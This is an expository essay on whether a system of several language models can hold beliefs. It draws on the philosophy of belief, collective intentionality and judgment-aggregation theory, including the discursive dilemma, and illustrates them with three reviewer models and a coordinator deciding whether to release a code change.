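# Can a system of many models hold beliefs? Whether distributed computation needs new categories of mental state

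## What does it mean to ask whether a system of many models believes something?

Many AI products now run several language models on one task. The models may answer the same question separately, each do a different step, or send one another messages. People describe such systems in the words they use for a single mind, saying that the system "thinks" the file is safe or "knows" the customer's address. Philosophers have long argued over similar talk about courts, companies and committees, and computer scientists have a theory of what a network of machines can know. Both the debate and the theory bear on whether a belief can belong to the whole system, to the models in it, to both or to neither.

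For example, a software company might use three language models, A, B and C, to review each change to its code. Each model gives a verdict on two propositions: p, that the change passes its tests, and q, that the change is within what the user authorised. Release requires both, so each model also gives a verdict on "p and q", which means that the change may be released. A coordinator, which could be a fourth model or a short program, collects the verdicts and acts on the result.

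| | p: passes its tests | q: authorised | p and q: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |

*Three kinds of collective attitudes*, by the philosopher Christian List, gives the same pattern for three people. Suppose the coordinator counts the votes on p and on q. Each gets two out of three, so the coordinator releases the change, although a direct vote on release would have blocked it. The system has acted as if it believed the change was fit for release. Only A judged that it was, and the coordinator never counted A's verdict on release. The coordinator drew the same conclusion, but if it is a ten-line script, few people would say it believes anything. So either the system as a whole believes the change is fit for release, or nobody does.

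### Accounts of belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use the word for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it in nearly the same words. Belief in this sense doesn't require reflection. People believe that they have heads, for example, but seldom think about it. Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. We report beliefs in the form "S believes that P", and replace "believes" with a verb like "hopes" or "doubts" for other attitudes. In the release case, P is clear enough, and the dispute is over what S can be.

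The definition leaves open what it takes to regard something as true, and philosophers have given several accounts. Under each account, an investigator would look for a belief in a different place in a system of many parts.

On the representational account, a believer has an internal representation of the proposition, which it can use to draw conclusions or work out how to get what it wants. Jerry Fodor thought of these representations as sentences in an inner language, while other philosophers compare them to maps. An investigator using this account would search the release system's memory for an item that means "the change may be released", then check which components read it and what they do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make this kind of search in "language agents", programs that wrap a language model in files of observations, goals and plans. Their best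 candidate for a belief is a sentence in the agent's memory file that states what is believed, because the program feeds such sentences to the model when it plans. The presence of the words alone is not enough, because B's prompt also contains "the change may be released" as part of the question B has to answer. A log entry that the coordinator consults before it deploys is a better candidate, though it may sit in a shared file that is not any single component's memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents with a single model at the core, so anyone who extends their argument to several models has to decide whose memory counts.

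Dispositionalists care less about what a system stores. For them, believing P means being disposed to act and react as though P were true. This includes assenting to P, showing surprise if it turns out false, and relying on it when making plans. The investigator would therefore ask the system whether the change is ready, report a fault after release to see whether the system withdraws the change, and set it a task that depends on the change being live. The results may differ between the coordinator and B. An old problem with inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour also applies to systems. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, so behaviour reveals a belief only together with a desire. Similarly, a system that releases a change may take it to be sound, or may have instructions that put speed above soundness. Some dispositionalists, including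 Eric Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise. On his view, a system with all the right behaviour and inferences but no experience would be a borderline believer.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its functional role, which consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that philosophers often treat as typical of belief. Reflecting on premises one believes tends to produce belief in what follows from them. Looking at a thing in good conditions tends to produce beliefs about its visible properties. Believing that an action would bring about something one wants tends to produce an intention to do it. A believer who has reason to be sincere tends to say what it believes. In the release system, the coordinator's tally follows from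 p and q, leads to deployment, and would appear in a status report, but it is connected to the code through A, B and C. The state that fills the role of belief might therefore involve all four components. List defines a group's beliefs in a similar way, as whichever states of the organised collective play the role of beliefs, and such states can consist of members and procedures together. Philosophers dispute how closely the role must match the human one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that philosophers who take the role from an empirical theory of human cognition may deny that language agents have any beliefs.

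On the interpretive account, a believer is any system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" by a strategy that Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. Dennett argues that this does not make everything a believer. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but this gives us no prediction we did not already have. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, but its "beliefs" are barely about heat, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank. As a system gains more ways of finding things out and more ways of acting, it becomes harder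 to interpret its states as being about anything else.

A release system that only counts votes is much like a thermostat, and anyone who has read its script can predict what it will do. The intentional stance would be far more useful for predicting a larger system that reruns tests when a library changes, asks the user for wider permission and withdraws a release after a complaint. By 1981 Dennett insisted that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. His earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) is more open to the objection that this makes belief depend on the observer, because it counted a thing as an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategies for explaining it.

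AI researchers have adopted this idea as a working definition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) counts a system as having a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. The same paper warns that language models are harder to treat this way than people or animals, because what they seem to believe changes easily with context and they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A system of several models with different prompts is unlikely to be any easier to treat this way.

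### How the models fit together

What an investigator finds will depend on how the models are connected. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as a set of agents in a shared environment, plus a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and an orchestration policy that governs their work. Each agent has a model that does the reasoning, a set of tools, its own memory, and a rule that determines its next action from its past actions and observations. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, defines an agent more broadly, as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. The prompt contains general instructions, information about the current circumstances and the task. For Weber, the prompt gives an agent its identity, and the model behind it is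 in principle interchangeable. A, B and C could therefore be three running copies of one model, with the same weights, and still be three components, because each has its own context.

The release system as described is an ensemble, in which several models answer the same question separately and a rule combines their answers. A, B and C each receive the code and return their verdicts without exchanging anything, and only the coordinator's tally combines those verdicts. The rule need not be a count. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) lists majority voting, methods that seek consensus, and a judge agent that makes the final decision.

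The company could instead build a pipeline, in which each component does a different step. A runs the tests and reports on p, B compares the change with the user's permissions and reports on q, C drafts the release note, and the coordinator assigns the steps and reads the results. Perhaps only the coordinator considers "p and q". *InconLens* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in such systems, describes the coordinator, or orchestrator, as keeping the global view of progress, with messages that summarise the state of the whole system. *DiLLS* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs separate agents for web pages, files and code. Centrally controlled designs like this dominated in practice in 2025, according to Weber, so the coordinator's context is the natural first place to look for a belief of the whole system. But a belief found there might be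 only the coordinator's own. It is also unclear whether B is part of whatever holds the belief, if anything does. Weber treats agents that check others' actions against access rights as supervisors outside the task, which would make B a check on the believer rather than a part of it.

In an agent network, no component is in charge. The components write to each other directly or share a memory. Weber mentions blackboards (common workspaces that every agent can read and write to), voting and auctions. In MetaGPT, another example in *DiLLS*, all agents draw on a shared pool of messages. C might post a failing test, A might rerun it and withdraw its approval, and B might read neither post. The grounds for releasing the change are then partly in the pool and partly in each agent's private memory.

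Kim and colleagues point out that all of a single agent's reasoning steps have access to one stream of memory, whereas several agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose detail in doing so. They cite a figure of 34 per cent for the overlap between agents' pictures of the world after ten interactions. How the agents are organised also affects the system's output. Across 260 configurations of models, tasks and topologies, Kim and colleagues found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 where agents worked in isolation and by 4.4 where a coordinator checked their work. Two systems built from the same models can therefore end up treating different things as true.

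### Three kinds of collective attitude

Engineers already speak of belief in these systems, but they ascribe it to different things. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent its own internal belief state. *Stream of Belief* (2026) describes a "collective belief state" of the whole system, which the agents reach when further communication conveys nothing significant. This definition concerns the flow of information, so agents could in principle meet it while still disagreeing, and it doesn't require the system to act on the result.

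In List's classification, an aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes under a stated rule. If two of three spam filters in an ensemble classify a message as spam, the ensemble's aggregate view under majority rule is that the message is spam. An observer can compute such a summary for any collection, even one whose members do not interact. The result depends on the rule, and List thinks it is a mistake to look for a group's aggregate attitude independent of any rule.

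An attitude is common to a group when every member holds it, every member believes that every other member holds it, every member believes that every other member believes this, and so on without end. Servers that must all switch to a new data format at the same moment need something like this, since one that switches alone will fail. If servers have attitudes at all, they could form a common one from a notice that every server reads and can verify the others have read. They could not form one from messages sent over an unreliable link, because the sender cannot verify that its message arrived, the receiver cannot verify that its confirmation arrived, and every further confirmation has the same problem. List takes the point from Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, who illustrated it with a story about two generals and a messenger.

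Corporate attitudes belong to the group as an agent in its own right and guide what the group does. For example, a maintenance service made up of many agents might keep a record of which software versions are fit to run, and keep acting on it as individual instances start and stop. If the service itself passes the tests for being an agent, its view that version 12 is fit to run is a corporate attitude, and it can hold that view even if no instance now running has ever considered version 12.

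The kinds also differ in what they supervene on, meaning what has to change for the attitude to change. The majority view on release can change only if some reviewer changes its verdict on release. A common attitude can also lapse because the members change their minds about one another. Suppose that B, in the release system, rejects p but keeps its other verdicts. All three verdicts on release stay the same, but p loses its majority, so the coordinator stops the release. The system's position on release therefore depends on verdicts about other matters, and List suggests that the result of such a procedure is better seen as a potential corporate attitude than as an aggregate one.

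### Four possible answers

There are four broad answers to who believes that the change may be released, and someone might well give one answer for an ensemble and a different one for a network.

The boldest reading is that the whole system believes it, in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever its parts believe. Having simple or mindless parts does not by itself rule this out. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's remark that human beings are assemblages of cells, each of them a mindless mechanism, and concludes that an AI system's mechanical make-up does not rule out agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* adds that ascribing beliefs and intentions to human organisations helps to predict what they do, and that holding them responsible seems to presuppose that they literally intended something.

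Others would say that only the parts believe anything. Anthony Quinton held that saying a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members believe it. On this view, A believes that the change may be released, B and C do not, and "the system believes it" is false or at best a loose way of speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) describes a tension throughout the debate, in which shared attitudes seem to be more than a sum of individual ones, yet every attitude an individual has seems to be that individual's own. Margaret Gilbert used the first of these ideas to argue against Quinton's view. Two committees may have the same members, all of whom know that they all disapprove of spandex in the office, yet only the committee on dress has a view about spandex. Similarly, the same three models could review code in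 one system and invoices in another. In a further case, politicians vote for a ban that none of them personally favours, yet observers would ascribe support for the ban to the group.

A third answer is that the whole has a real state that guides what it does, but "belief" is the wrong name for it. The politicians might accept the ban, meaning that they treat it as right in what they do together, without believing in it. Another proposal is "quasi-belief", a state we ascribe to a system only because doing so makes sense of its behaviour, without claiming that the system has a mind.

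The last answer is that no mental category applies, because a full description of the system's votes, files and messages leaves nothing out. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland say something similar about humans, and expect a mature science to discard beliefs as it discarded phlogiston. A milder sceptic accepts human belief but treats "the system believes" as a useful fiction. In defence of group belief, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that false theories sometimes predict well, but that predictive success is at least some evidence of truth. The line between this answer and the first is also not sharp. Some instrumentalists hold that beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. No line runs across the ground, but it is still true that a country lies on the equator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Dennett's later work in this group, so a follower of his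 could sincerely say that the release system believes the change is fit, and mean little that the milder sceptic would deny.

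## Is a single mind or a single model already a distributed system?

People first used the word "belief" for one another, and every person is made of cells that believe nothing. Having parts therefore doesn't by itself rule out beliefs in the release system, even though a person can seem more unified than three reviewers and a coordinator. Parts that do have beliefs can also make up a whole that has none. Most of the passengers on a bus may believe that it is late, but few people would count the busload as an additional believer.

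We therefore can't tell whether a system believes anything just by checking whether its parts do. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe a related mistake in popular writing about language models, the "just an X" fallacy. A sceptic observes that a model completes text and concludes that it only completes text. By the same reasoning, a great mathematician would be just a bag of water. More careful sceptics add that text prediction explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding out of "everything" has already assumed that the model doesn't understand. Their reply removes an objection to the view that composite things can have beliefs, but it applies equally to the busload, so someone who attributes beliefs to the release system needs a further argument.

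Even a chatbot with one model combines that model with other software. As Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a bare language model is a function from a text to probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). It does nothing until a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Shanahan thinks it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive. The word becomes more apt as engineers add ways of finding things out and acting on them, because its original use is in situations like that of someone who goes to see whether a pot is full and reports back. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly direct questions about internal representation mainly at the model and questions about action mainly at the chatbot built on it. They find strong evidence of internal representation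 but inconclusive evidence of action. Reviewer A, taken alone, may therefore have the content of a belief in its network but need ordinary software to act on it.

### Persons and their parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett separated two levels of explanation. At the personal level, a woman pulls her hand off the stove because it hurts. At the subpersonal level, nerves carry signals to her spinal cord and brain, and muscles contract. Both explanations can be correct, but the pain belongs to the woman, so it would be a mistake to look for a nerve that is in pain.

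Psychologists and linguists often credit people with stored information that they cannot report. For example, a speaker hears at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and on some theories this is because her language system applies a grammatical rule. She may never have heard of the rule, and may even deny it if a linguist states it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called states like this, which help produce beliefs without being beliefs, "subdoxastic". Stich thought two features set beliefs apart from them. We have conscious access to our beliefs, and our beliefs are inferentially integrated, meaning they combine with one another to yield new conclusions. Suppose the speaker believes that if the rule holds, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believed the rule, she could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She cannot draw that conclusion from the rule in her language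 system, because it is available only for processing sentences.

So philosophers already have a category for information that belongs to a part and isn't a belief of the whole, and it fits the release system fairly well. Suppose B's context contains the information that the user allowed changes on the test server only, and B sends the coordinator just a "no" on q. The information affects what the system does, but the coordinator can't use it to work out that a release to the test server would be fine. For the system as a whole, the information is like the speaker's grammatical rule. But B can report it and reason from it, so it may be an ordinary belief of B's. Stich didn't need to consider that possibility, since nobody supposes that the language system is itself a believer.

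A state can also have one of Stich's two features, conscious access and integration with other beliefs, without the other. A later essay on the Brains Blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who can bring a principle of syntax to mind and is disposed to judge it true, but whose representation of it is cut off from her other beliefs. Her conscious access to the principle suggests that she believes it, but the lack of integration suggests that she doesn't. Nobody has settled whether any AI system is conscious, so in the release case we have to rely mostly on integration to judge whether a state is a belief.

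In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object to neuroscientists writing of brains that believe, interpret and decide. They call this the mereological fallacy, which is ascribing to a part what makes sense only for the whole. They consider such talk nonsensical rather than false, because our grounds for saying that someone believes something are what that human being says and does, and nothing would count as a brain doing the same. Dennett replied that he had made much the same point about persons in 1969, but that it doesn't rule out using the words in a weaker sense for parts. In his view, scientists may treat a subsystem as having something like beliefs if that helps to explain the person, provided that they go on to explain the subsystem by simpler ones, and eventually reach parts that a simple machine could replace.

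Bennett and Hacker's charge has some force against the claim that one layer of A's network believes the tests passed, but much less against the claim that A believes it. A itself answers questions and gives reasons, so any reason to deny that A has beliefs would have to apply to A running alone too. The charge doesn't apply to the claim that the whole system believes something, because that claim doesn't transfer anything from a whole to its part. Dennett's permissive reply makes it easier to find beliefs at every level, but if usefulness is the only test, we learn little from finding one beyond the predictions it supports.

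### One network, many propositions

A more serious threat to belief comes from the way neural networks store information. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items. They called this assumption "propositional modularity" and defined attitudes as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states with a causal role (quoted in Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*). Discreteness means that a person can usually gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest, and that one belief can cause an action while another that would have led to the same action does nothing. In their example, Alice believes that she can read her e-mail at the office and that she can speak to her research assistant there, and she wants to do both. We assume that there is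 a fact about which belief took her to the office on a given morning.

They then built a small network for which a question like this seems to have no answer. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as patterns on the input units, and trained the network until its output was high for the true ones and low for the false ones. Training adjusted one shared set of weights, so nearly every weight helped to store every proposition. When the network gives a high output for "dogs have fur", the whole set of weights produces it, and nobody can say that the network used one stored proposition and left the others idle. They also trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs", and its weights differed throughout from those of the first. Both networks had stored "dogs have fur", but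 they could find no common feature, described in terms of network theory, that made this so.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory for propositions works like these networks, then nothing in people's heads corresponds to the everyday idea of a belief. In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich restated this as a claim about certain sorts of connectionist (neural-network) models. The argument therefore leaves open whether brains or large language models are of that sort.

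One reply is that a network's separate beliefs may be found in its activations, the temporary values its units take while it processes an input, instead of in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated this and answered that activations last a moment, whereas beliefs may last for years. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which people keep even while asleep, from occurrent judgments, which are active at a given time. Dispositional beliefs would lie in the weights and occurrent judgments in the activations. On this view, Alice's two beliefs could share their storage, and whichever became active that morning would be the one that took her to the office.

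Clark replied that two networks with different weights may still share patterns visible only at a higher level of description, such as how their hidden-unit activity for related inputs falls into groups. Other philosophers deny that everyday psychology makes any claim about internal architecture. A dispositionalist can say that both networks "believe" dogs have fur because both answer correctly, and can treat the question about Alice as one about what she would have done if her assistant had been away.

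Later experiments support the first two replies to some extent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activations for a square, the model's choice of legal moves changed accordingly. A network with shared weights can therefore have states that an investigator can tell apart and change one at a time. But a game board is small and simple, and the result doesn't show that a model's lasting beliefs about the world are separate in the same way.

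A system of several models can satisfy propositional modularity more easily than a single network can. If the coordinator records p and q as separate entries, an engineer can delete one, keep the other, and see which led to the release.

### What would count as a belief in one model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to some degree. The first is accuracy: the state should be right about matters where we expect the model to have true beliefs, since otherwise it cannot help to explain the model's success. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because "true" and "accepted by most Westerners" apply to nearly the same sentences in any usable set of examples. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital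 of France", to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of a published probe fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

Coherence requires that the state be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. A model that represents the cup as being to the right of the dog should also represent the dog as being to the left of the cup. Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity, because the internal direction that separates true from false sentences can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. They admit that this requirement is partly for the investigator's convenience, and that better tools may make it easier to meet.

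Their last requirement is use, meaning that the model has to rely on the state in working out what to say. This is the requirement closest to what functionalists ask for. A researcher could test for it by shifting the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and checking whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applies all four requirements to classifiers trained to detect what models treat as true, and reports that use and accuracy seem satisfied and coherence seems partly satisfied.

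These standards also apply to the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, which might look like a committee inside a single model. The experts are alternative blocks of weights within some layers, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Its developers checked whether the experts specialised by topic and found no obvious pattern. An expert receives a list of numbers partway through a calculation and returns another list, which the model adds to the stream of activations that all later layers share. Nobody can ask an expert whether the tests passed, and it has no context of its own in which to keep an answer. Any state that passes the four tests would run through the shared stream, so it would belong to the whole model. Each reviewer in the release system, by contrast, takes the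 whole question and gives a whole answer.

### How steady a model's beliefs are

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give some reason to think that this has become easier. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they gave a model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then used a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 for correct ranking, where chance gives 0.5. Adding a second number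 brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often changed their decisions when the same problem appeared as a bet.

At least on yes-or-no questions of this kind, a capable model thus behaves much as if it consulted one estimate. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call the estimate a belief. They also found that the estimate changes as the model reasons. When two models reasoned several times about the same case, about half of the variation in their probabilities depended on which passage of reasoning they had just written.

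Conversation can move a model's answers further. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. Each model also changed its choice of action in about 40 per cent of cases. The debaters had instructions to defend a side, so some of these changes may come from models continuing to play that role.

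Internal measurements don't remove the doubt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers. They made sure it still worked when the user announced "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. Then they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The model hadn't taken part in that conversation, and the researchers had put someone else's script into its context. On questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", the factual and non-factual answers switched sides, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were.

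*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much more stability. Models played historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They took on the characters convincingly, but their internal representations of such claims hardly changed. Even after further training on 300 answers in character, the representations shifted by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false sentences and 1 of true ones, and the larger model defended the claims under challenge 14.2 per cent of the time. Training that makes a model broadly malicious had a larger effect. Representations of falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities shifted by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time.

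The two results are compatible because Sturgeon and colleagues tested settled facts about the world, while Lampinen and colleagues saw the reversal on topics under discussion, including the model's own nature. A model may have a fairly fixed view of light waves but hardly any fixed view of itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also supports this view. The researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and could rarely get it to drop the claim under normal questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen had no such effect, which led the researchers to think that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed.

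A model's views seem to shift most easily on the topic under discussion, which here is whether to approve a software change. If C approves the change after reading ten messages in its favour, a fresh copy of the same model may well reject it, so an investigator who questions only the copy won't learn what C's view was. People also change their minds in conversation, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how much stability over time belief requires.

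### Fragmented minds

Human beliefs also vary with the occasion, and philosophers have a theory of this that doesn't involve several believers. The theory, called fragmentation, holds that one person's beliefs lie in separate stores, each of which serves some tasks and not others. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), recalled once believing that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs are inconsistent, but different parts of his system of beliefs guided him on different occasions, and no part contained all three.

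Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea with a puzzle about spelling. Most English speakers can say at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but many can't come up with a word that has that ending when asked for one. Elga and Rayo would use a table that lists the information a person has available for each task, because it is unhelpful to ask whether the person knows the answer without specifying the task.

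Sometimes the stores conflict openly, as when a man says a glass walkway is safe but clings to the rail. Some philosophers count only the state behind his words as belief, because they think it is more responsive to evidence or better integrated with his other beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that both states meet these standards imperfectly, so they are equally good candidates for belief. If so, an investigator has no general reason to prefer a system's reports over its behavior when judging what it believes.

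A table like Elga and Rayo's would describe the release system quite well. For the tasks of deploying and of answering a user who asks C about permissions, the system has the information that the change is authorised. A user who asks B gets the opposite answer. The table records this without contradiction and needs no new kind of mental state. It works equally well for a pipeline in which only one component has read the user's instructions.

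However, we still have to decide whose information the table lists. Lewis's fragments were all his because they guided one man around one town, and he could correct the conflict between them once he noticed it. A, B and C exchange nothing, so the ensemble can register B's disagreement with C only as a number in a count. Each store of information may also belong to a separate believer already, since B can take questions and defend its answers, which no fragment of Lewis could do. If so, the reviewers' disagreement looks more like one between three colleagues than like Lewis's conflicting beliefs about the railway, and fragmentation by itself gives no reason to add a fourth believer who holds all their views at once.

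## Does combining the components' answers give the whole a belief?

A, B and C each have a view of the software change, and the coordinator might give the system a view of its own by combining theirs. The obvious method is a majority vote on every proposition. The table shows the result, with an extra column for "not (p and q)", which means that the change fails at least one of the two requirements.

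| | p | q | p and q | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each reviewer's verdicts are consistent, but the majority verdicts are not. Majorities accept that the change passes its tests, that the user authorised it, and that these are not both true. This happens because A and B form the majority for p, A and C form the majority for q, and only A is in both.

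Legal scholars noticed this pattern first. Kornhauser and Sager described a court of three judges in which one majority finds that the contract was valid, another majority finds that the defendant broke it, and a third majority finds him not liable. List and Pettit (2002) argue in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that any group that judges connected questions can face the same problem, which they call the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every premise has a majority. If the software company added a third requirement for release, its coordinator could release a change that all three reviewers wanted to block.

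The votes can take place at different times. A political party may vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then find in September that these decisions limit what it can say about other spending. An AI system that keeps a log of past verdicts could face the same problem.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether any other rule could avoid the problem. They consider a group of at least two members and a set of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q" and its negation. A rule takes every member's judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. They want the group's set to be complete (for each proposition, it contains either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains every proposition under consideration that follows from the others it contains). They assume that each member's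 own judgments already have these properties, and place three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments, however much the members disagree.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap judgments with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

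The theorem is that no rule meets all three conditions and always returns a complete, consistent and deductively closed set. The release system shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so propositions with equal support must get the same verdict. In the table, p, q and "not (p and q)" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it is committed to both "p and q" and its negation, which is inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q". That entails p, which it has not accepted, so the set is not deductively closed.

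For larger odd-sized groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, so the three counts stay equal. For even-sized groups, they choose a case where half the members accept "p and q" and half accept its negation.

The proof doesn't depend on the threshold for acceptance, so raising it to two-thirds doesn't help a group that needs an answer to every question. List and Pettit think universal domain and anonymity are hard to reject, but admit that systematicity is demanding. Later versions of the theorem use other conditions. Dietrich and List's *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (2009) discusses one that keeps universal domain and the demand for a rational result, but replaces anonymity and systematicity with three requirements: no single member dictates the result, the group follows its members where they are unanimous, and its judgment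 on each proposition depends only on their judgments on that proposition. Whether any rule can meet all these conditions depends on which propositions the group considers.

### What each way out gives up

A designer who wants a usable verdict has to drop at least one condition on the rule for combining answers or accept a result that is not fully rational.

| Procedure | Result in the example | What it gives up |
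|---|---|---|
| Vote on p and on q, then infer the rest | release | systematicity |
| Vote only on "p and q" | block, with no verdict on p or q | systematicity, and here completeness |
| Let one component decide | release if A decides, block if B or C does | anonymity |
| Accept only what all three reviewers accept | no verdict | completeness |
| Allow only certain patterns of disagreement | the rule does not cover this case | universal domain |

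The coordinator used the premise-based procedure at the start. It produces a consistent result because p and q are logically independent, so any combination of verdicts on them is possible. But the designer has to choose which propositions to treat as premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this. Suppose the change would delete the customer database. One reviewer might judge first whether the user authorised it and then whether to release it. Another might start out convinced that nobody should release such a change, and infer that the user can't have meant to authorise it.

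With the conclusion-based procedure, the system blocks the change but can't give the developer a reason, because rejecting "p and q" doesn't show which of the two is false. To give a reason, the coordinator would have to overrule the majority on p or the majority on q. Each majority has two votes, so the count doesn't favour either choice.

If the coordinator is a language model, it could read the three verdicts and form its own judgment. If its judgments are consistent, so are the system's. But the system's view is then just one component's view, which gives a philosopher like Quinton, who thinks only the members of a group have beliefs, no reason to change his mind. A company could instead let the coordinator decide only when the majorities conflict. List and Pettit note that this limited power violates systematicity as well as anonymity.

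List proved that majority voting also avoids the dilemma in a group with an odd number of members if they can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, those in favour are all on one side of those against. The member in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group ends up with that member's judgments. A, B and C can't form such a row because all three would have to stand at an end, C for the vote on p, B for the vote on q, and A for the vote on "p and q". Letting the reviewers exchange messages before they vote might change their opinions enough to make such a row possible, but designers can't count on it.

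Requiring unanimity keeps a group's judgments consistent, but the group will often reach no judgment, and if it requires unanimity on everything, it may be unable to act. List and Pettit also consider letting a group keep its inconsistent judgments, or refuse to draw conclusions from them. They reject both options because such judgments could hardly guide action.

### Is the group's view irreducible?

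Some philosophers take these results to show that a group's attitudes are more than a summary of its members' attitudes. List states the argument in terms of supervenience. Under propositionwise supervenience, the members' attitudes to a proposition settle the group's attitude to that same proposition, as when a group takes a majority vote on every question. The impossibility results imply that, except in special cases, such a group isn't guaranteed to stay rational as its members' opinions vary. A rational group's attitudes therefore have to supervene holistically, which means that its attitude to a proposition depends on the members' attitudes to a set of connected propositions, and perhaps on other things they contribute.

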